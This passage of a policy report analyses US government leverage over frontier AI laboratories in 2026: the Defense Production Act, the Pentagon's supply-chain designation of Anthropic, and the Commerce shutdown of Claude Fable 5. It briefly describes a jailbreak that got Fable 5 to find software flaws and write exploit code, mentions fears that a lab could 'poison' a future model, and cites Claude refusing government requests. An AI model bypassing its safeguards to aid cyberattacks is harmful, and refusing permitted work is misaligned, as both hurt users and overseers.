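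That early ruling could settle the dispute in practice. If the judge suspended the order, the laboratory could stop the run after perhaps a week and finish its tests. Otherwise, the run would continue through months of argument. Even if the laboratory eventually won, the model would already exist, and the tests meant to come before it would have lost much of their value.

### The steel seizure case

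If the courts decided that the DPA did not cover the order, the president might claim that the Constitution gives him the power as commander-in-chief. The main obstacle would be Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, a 1952 Supreme Court case.

In April that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that a steel shortage would endanger American troops, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

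Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions. One was the DPA, which still contained Title II at the time. The government admitted that it had not followed the DPA's seizure procedure, which it called too slow for the crisis.

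Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. He thought a president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action, and less when Congress has been silent. A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

Under Jackson's test, the order's legality depends on how a court reads Title I. If the statute covers the order, Congress has authorised it and Youngstown is little help to the laboratory. If it does not, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, which in Youngstown were not enough to justify seizing steel mills during a war. Seizing the laboratory would be even harder to defend, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953.

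*Youngstown* limits what a president can do alone. Congress could authorize the government to direct or take over AI laboratories, although the Constitution would require the government to pay for any property it took.

The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, which was very fast. The hypothetical laboratory wanted a 42-day delay, so even a case decided that quickly would end after the delay was over.

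### Why effort is hard to compel

Truman's order could have kept the steel mills running because the mills, the materials and the methods already existed. A frontier training run depends much more on the judgement of a few specialists.

A Title I order binds the company, not its employees. Researchers who think a training run is dangerous can resign, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Courts do not normally order people to keep working for an employer, even when they have signed a contract. In California, home to several frontier laboratories, researchers who leave can usually join a competitor, because the state generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements.

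Resignations could easily delay training by more time than the order saved. Suppose the order brings the start of pre-training forward by six weeks, but a third of the team resigns and the run can't begin until the company replaces them, which delays it by 13 weeks. Pre-training then starts seven weeks later than the managers had planned.

People who stay can also do the work slowly or badly without openly disobeying. An official can count tonnes of steel but can't easily tell whether a laboratory is training a model as well as it could. Staff could start the run on time with untested settings and watch it fail after two weeks, or spend a month on a software fault that they would normally fix in days. To prove bad faith, the government would need experts who understood the run as well as the people running it.

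This protection may be unreliable. Many researchers might accept the government's view of the Chinese threat, or stay for the pay. Physicists' refusals to work on the hydrogen bomb did not stop its development. If the people who resigned joined a faster American competitor, the country's overall pace, which is what the government cares about, might not slow at all.

Automation would also weaken researchers' power to refuse. Anthropic still needs its staff to supervise the research that Claude leads. If AI systems could run nearly all the work, a government would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

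### Why a threat can work without a lawful order

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in their dispute over the military use of Claude. Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, reported that some experts considered this use unprecedented and open to legal challenge. But Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Baker likewise argues that, with the act in general, officials can sometimes get what they want in a private discussion because both sides know that the power might exist.

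A company should fight an order only if it expects fighting to cost less than obeying. Suppose obeying would cost C, fighting would cost F, and the order has a probability p of surviving in court. A company that fights and loses pays both costs, so the expected cost of fighting is F + pC. This is less than C only if F < (1 − p)C.

Suppose a laboratory would lose 100, in whatever units it uses, by giving up its whole six-week delay, and 50 by fighting the order, which has only a 25% chance of surviving. The laboratory should fight, because it would lose 50 but expect to save 75. Now suppose the government asks it to give up only two of the six weeks, a loss of about 33. The expected saving from fighting falls to about 25, so the laboratory should give in, although the government's legal position is just as weak. Officials who want a laboratory to hurry may therefore do better with a series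 of small demands than with one large order.

Besides paying lawyers, a company that fights the government risks losing contracts, unsettling investors and incurring other penalties, such as the supply-chain risk designation that Hegseth sought against Anthropic. The threat is stronger when competitors have already agreed to the government's terms.

Congress can also make such threats politically risky for the government. Senators Warren and Kim, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the DPA. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were preparing to take control of both chambers. A president who used the act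 to make a laboratory train faster might soon have to ask a hostile Congress to renew it.

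## What happened when the Pentagon tried to override a laboratory's limits?

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was part of a longer dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, and the administration responded by trying to shut the company out of government work. The administration never tried to speed up Anthropic's research, but the dispute is the best evidence of how Washington treats a frontier laboratory that refuses a national-security demand.

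### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. Pentagon staff used a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers had. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which usually means attacks by weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control.

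In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. His memorandum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

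Amodei defended the restriction on autonomous attacks to the Pentagon by saying he thought Claude could not yet carry them out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials might lawfully hold many scattered records about a city's residents, and an AI system could combine them into a detailed profile of each one. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

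Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If he was right, Anthropic's restrictions would have blocked nothing the military planned. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Hegseth thought the law and elected leaders should, while Anthropic did not trust the law to keep up with the technology.

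### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the government, or treat it as essential, using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

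Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, including the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

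A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban was potentially much worse for Anthropic than losing its government contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, are both major Pentagon contractors. Without them, Anthropic could not have trained new models or run Claude for its customers.

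### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March.

- **Control of the model.** Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which would leave the Pentagon running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".
- **A say in operations.** He accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in military decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction.
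- **Doubts about a past operation.** An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the contract allowed.
- **Publicity.** Michael thought that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations and become increasingly hostile in the press.

The second reason is the strongest, because a commander who needed an exception in the middle of an attack could not wait for a company to approve it. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation was illegal, accepted that a supplier able to restrict uses during an operation creates "a single point of failure". Thayer (2026) made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty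 created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

The claim about control held up less well. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on Pentagon systems. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using. Government lawyers eventually stopped arguing that the company might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry would apply to the Pentagon's other AI suppliers.

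The dispute about the past operation is also weak evidence, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael did not identify any attempt by the company to stop it.

By November Michael was giving a simpler explanation. "They don't want to do the things that we need them to do," he told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons. The limits he described were broader than the two restrictions Anthropic insisted on keeping in the negotiations.

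### Two laws behind one label

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no American company that had received one before.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
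|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for national-security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Usual notice to the company | None | 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Court review | Barred if the government limits disclosure of its decision | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic in 2026 | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful | The appeals court upheld it |

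Hegseth skipped the usual 30 days under FASCSA by treating the risk as urgent.

The case against the Section 3252 designation starts with the law's definition of supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that these words describe hidden hostile acts, such as a secret backdoor. Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract that the Pentagon signed. Congress also passed the law out of concern about foreign threats to computer equipment.

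Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. An obvious alternative was to let the contract end and buy from another supplier. Neither law clearly supported his ban on all commercial activity, which extended far beyond the government's own purchases.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or bar it from switching suppliers.

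On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the administration had punished the company for speech protected by the First Amendment and denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Hegseth had misused Section 3252 and acted without a reasoned basis.

The government's best answer to the free-speech claim was that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before Hegseth's announcement, and Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin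 thought Michael would not have written this to a company he believed might sabotage military software.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked the authority to issue it. The claim relied on *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case. Anthropic therefore won this case mainly because officials had retaliated against its speech. An administration that dropped a supplier without insulting it on social media would be much harder to beat in court.

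### The rulings in Washington

Anthropic has so far lost its other case, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran.

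On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for it. They thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not require proof of malice and considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, influence it through updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

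Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not intend "supply-chain risk" to cover a supplier that openly enforces its own limits (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Both rulings can stand because the two designations rest on different laws. But the judges disagreed about motive, since the majority in Washington also rejected the claim that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin's ruling is more persuasive on that point because she could compare the official explanation with what officials were writing at the time. The majority's view of reliability is harder to dismiss, because a restriction can make a product less useful to an army even if the supplier is honest about it. The question is whether Congress meant to call that a supply-chain risk, and Henderson's reading fits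 the ordinary meaning of the term better.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

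The full court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so the FASCSA designation remained in force. Lin's August ruling against the other designation was still in effect after the September decision in Washington. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who replaced Claude, and who kept using it?

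OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified Pentagon work on 28 February, the day after the ban. It claimed that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, limits much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted a debate about how much these limits bind the Pentagon, since the published wording may permit anything that the law and current Pentagon policy allow. If so, the Pentagon could change OpenAI's limits by changing its own policy, which it could not do with the limits for which it punished Anthropic.

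Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, had obeyed Trump and ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours of his post.

On 5 March, the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days, by about 1 September, and applied the ban to all contracts with defence companies. In court, the Justice Department retreated from the broadest version of the ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing on the law firm Wiley's website, lists its concessions: defence contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, provided Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The Pentagon could still forbid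 the latter use by other means.

Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity after 27 days. Contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk from the FASCSA designation, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create that risk.

The military used Claude even after the ban. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's announcement. CNBC later reported that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support the war even after talks with the company collapsed. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, in April. Amodei and senior White House officials also discussed working together on Mythos that month.

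It is less clear how much the Pentagon was still using Claude by autumn. When asked on 20 November whether the department was using it at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the uses that Anthropic forbids. His answer does not rule out other uses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended, which she attributed to her injunction.

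### What the punishment cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that full enforcement would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue figures are the company's own forecasts, made for a lawsuit, and the injunction prevented much of the forecast loss.

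The lost Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. In November the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors bought the shares knowing about the designation. A smaller laboratory that depended on defence work might not have survived a similar dispute.

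The ban also affected companies that were not part of the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment without any prior finding against them. In a separate brief, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how AI could go wrong.

In June Trump applied the Pentagon's position more broadly. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes a memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes what appears to be the same memorandum more narrowly, as a power to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy.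 It adds that Trump banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens. The ban addressed part of Anthropic's concern, but not Amodei's objection that some harmful surveillance is already lawful.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor titled its report on the change *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company replaced the old promise with published safety plans and regular reports on risk, including the August report that METR later reviewed.

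This reasoning resembles the national-security argument for speed, with a rival company in place of a rival country. A promise that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut safety work.

The evidence does not support linking the change to the Pentagon's pressure. Lin's detailed history of the negotiations does not mention the policy, and Hegseth's demand that day concerned military use. Anthropic must have drafted such an extensive rewrite before the meeting. The talks had been going on for months by then, so the timing does not completely rule out some influence, but competition with other companies is enough to explain the change.

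Anthropic therefore made a concession on the pace of its research, without any official having to ask, in the same week that it refused to loosen its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models.

### Could the same punishment reach a slower laboratory?

The dispute did not settle whether a government can compel a laboratory to work. Hegseth dropped the Defense Production Act threat and chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no judge had to decide what the act allows. The exclusion also did not get the Pentagon the product it had asked for, because Anthropic kept both restrictions.

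An official could try to extend the reliability argument to pace, since a laboratory that keeps postponing its next model might look like an unreliable supplier if the Pentagon depends on its models. The argument would be weaker than it was against Anthropic, because a delay leaves the current model working and gives the company no new way to interfere with it. But the D.C. Circuit's majority gave the Defense Secretary wide discretion to judge the risks of new technology. If that ruling stands, a laboratory that delays a model for safety reasons cannot be sure that a court would protect it from the same label.

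The Pentagon could punish Anthropic without losing much because OpenAI was ready to replace it. It could as easily punish a laboratory that slowed down while its competitors did not. If the whole industry slowed down together, the Pentagon would have no faster supplier to turn to after excluding a company. Officials who still wanted faster progress would then have much more reason to try to force companies to provide it.

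## When has Washington slowed a laboratory down?

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. But in June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order for voluntary government checks on new models, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two newest models because officials thought hackers could misuse them. National-security officials can therefore press a laboratory to hold back as well as to move faster.

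### The June order on frontier models

Trump's 2025 policies had mostly removed obstacles for AI companies. Officials became more cautious after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell then called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them that the model could apparently find security flaws in the world's software.

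The White House planned a 21 May event at which Trump would sign an order on testing such models, with technology executives present. He cancelled it, telling reporters that he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he cancelled only hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, and some in the industry wanted 14. On 2 June, without a ceremony, Trump signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days. BGR found few other changes.

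The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main terms for developers:

- **Classified tests.** Agencies had 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **Early access.** A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select.
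- **No licences.** Trump wrote that nothing in these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

O'Brien described the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order's text they come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. Neither delay would slow training, because a laboratory could work on its next model while it waited. A laboratory that finished models on 1 March and 1 September, for example, could release them on 31 March and 1 October.

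Critics worried about how officials would use their discretion. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but warned that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's role against companies such as Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that a voluntary process can become an expected one. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration was belatedly redoing what it had "hastily dismantled" when Trump repealed Biden's rules.

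The ban on licences was also limited to the order's section on frontier models. Another clause preserved the powers that departments already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cyber work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a cyberattack.

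Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Bessent, who spoke to him the same day.

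On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. According to the most detailed timetable, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours trying to persuade the company, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results.

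In a directive that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

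Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

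Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of his letter, lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

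Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes broader promises. For models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, the company would give the government early access to the models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. The June order had made early access optional, but Anthropic now had a strong reason never to decline it.

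On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, without a directive. It called the restriction a short-term step and released the models widely in July.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department normally controls an export by publishing a rule that lists the item and the countries it covers. An exporter then applies for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

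An "is informed" letter is much faster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters did not need review by other departments either.

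BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A chip maker that received one might have to stop supplying a particular Chinese buyer but could still sell to everyone else. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth.

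Lutnick could reach people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco asks Fable 5 to check some code, and the model's reply counts as a release of technology, Anthropic has exported that technology to Canada. Anthropic can't tell her apart from an American colleague, so it has to cut off both.

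Using a model probably does not count as an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user sees only answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

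*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any access to it. Export law fits weights best, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the people needed to fix the flaw. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all access is harder to justify and would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

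Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government argument that access to Fable might transfer the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. It also criticises Lutnick's use of one of the two legal provisions he cited. That provision concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he had restricted foreigners from every country.

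The critics have the better reading of the law. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic complied without suing, so officials did not need to win in court first, as with threats under the Defense Production Act. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

### Was the shutdown justified?

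Lutnick gave no explanation in his letter, so the government's reasons are known mainly from later statements. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly. He said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks.

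The best argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath. Anthropic considered the full cyber abilities too dangerous for the public, so only the safeguards kept hackers from using them. If someone had found one way past the safeguards, officials could reasonably worry that the next would expose more. Waiting for clear proof of danger might have meant waiting for a successful attack on a bank or a hospital.

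Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that no company can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

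Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given users something new. Older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. These were the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

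Kessler said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, handles the department's risk assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. They may have reached that view only after the shutdown. Even so, the public evidence suggests that officials could have left Fable 5 online while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

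Critics in Congress focused on the process. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what evidence he had used, and whether he had followed the notice procedure the law requires for emerging technologies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy in private letters to individual companies.

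Anthropic's earlier designation as a supply-chain risk also led some observers to suspect that officials were singling it out. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

### What rests on unnamed sources

The dates of the release, shutdown and restoration are well documented, as are the main terms of Lutnick's letters, but much of what happened on 11 and 12 June is not, because reporters relied on unnamed sources. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), for example, quotes an unnamed official who called Anthropic's conduct a betrayal of those who had wanted to give the company another chance.

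| Detail | Source | Public confirmation or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak | Two people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan | Amazon did not discuss it. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". |
| Officials set a 90-minute deadline | A person at or close to Anthropic, in Axios | Sacks confirmed a request to fix or withdraw the model, but reports differ on whether the deadline came before the letter or with it. |
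| Anthropic would not act on the warning | A person familiar with the administration's thinking, in Axios | Sacks said publicly that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. |
| The government had raised no objection to Fable's release | A source close to Anthropic, in Axios | Anthropic said it had explicit approval. |
| Officials feared that a China-linked group could reach Mythos | Anonymous sources, in press reports | An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. |

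Unnamed officials also said Anthropic had failed to honour the June order. That complaint is weak, because Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, which gave agencies until August to design the voluntary process. The Next Web reported that the White House finished the framework on time but would not publish it.

By then the process was less voluntary than the order had suggested. When asked in July what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

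### Why a release is easier to stop than research

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Lutnick gave no instructions about training, so the company could keep developing its next model and automating its research. The order affected research indirectly, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the new models for two weeks.

A few engineers can withdraw a model in one evening, and officials can easily confirm this because anyone with an account can see that the model is gone. An order to speed up or slow down a laboratory's research would have to hold for months, and outsiders cannot easily see how the laboratory runs that research.

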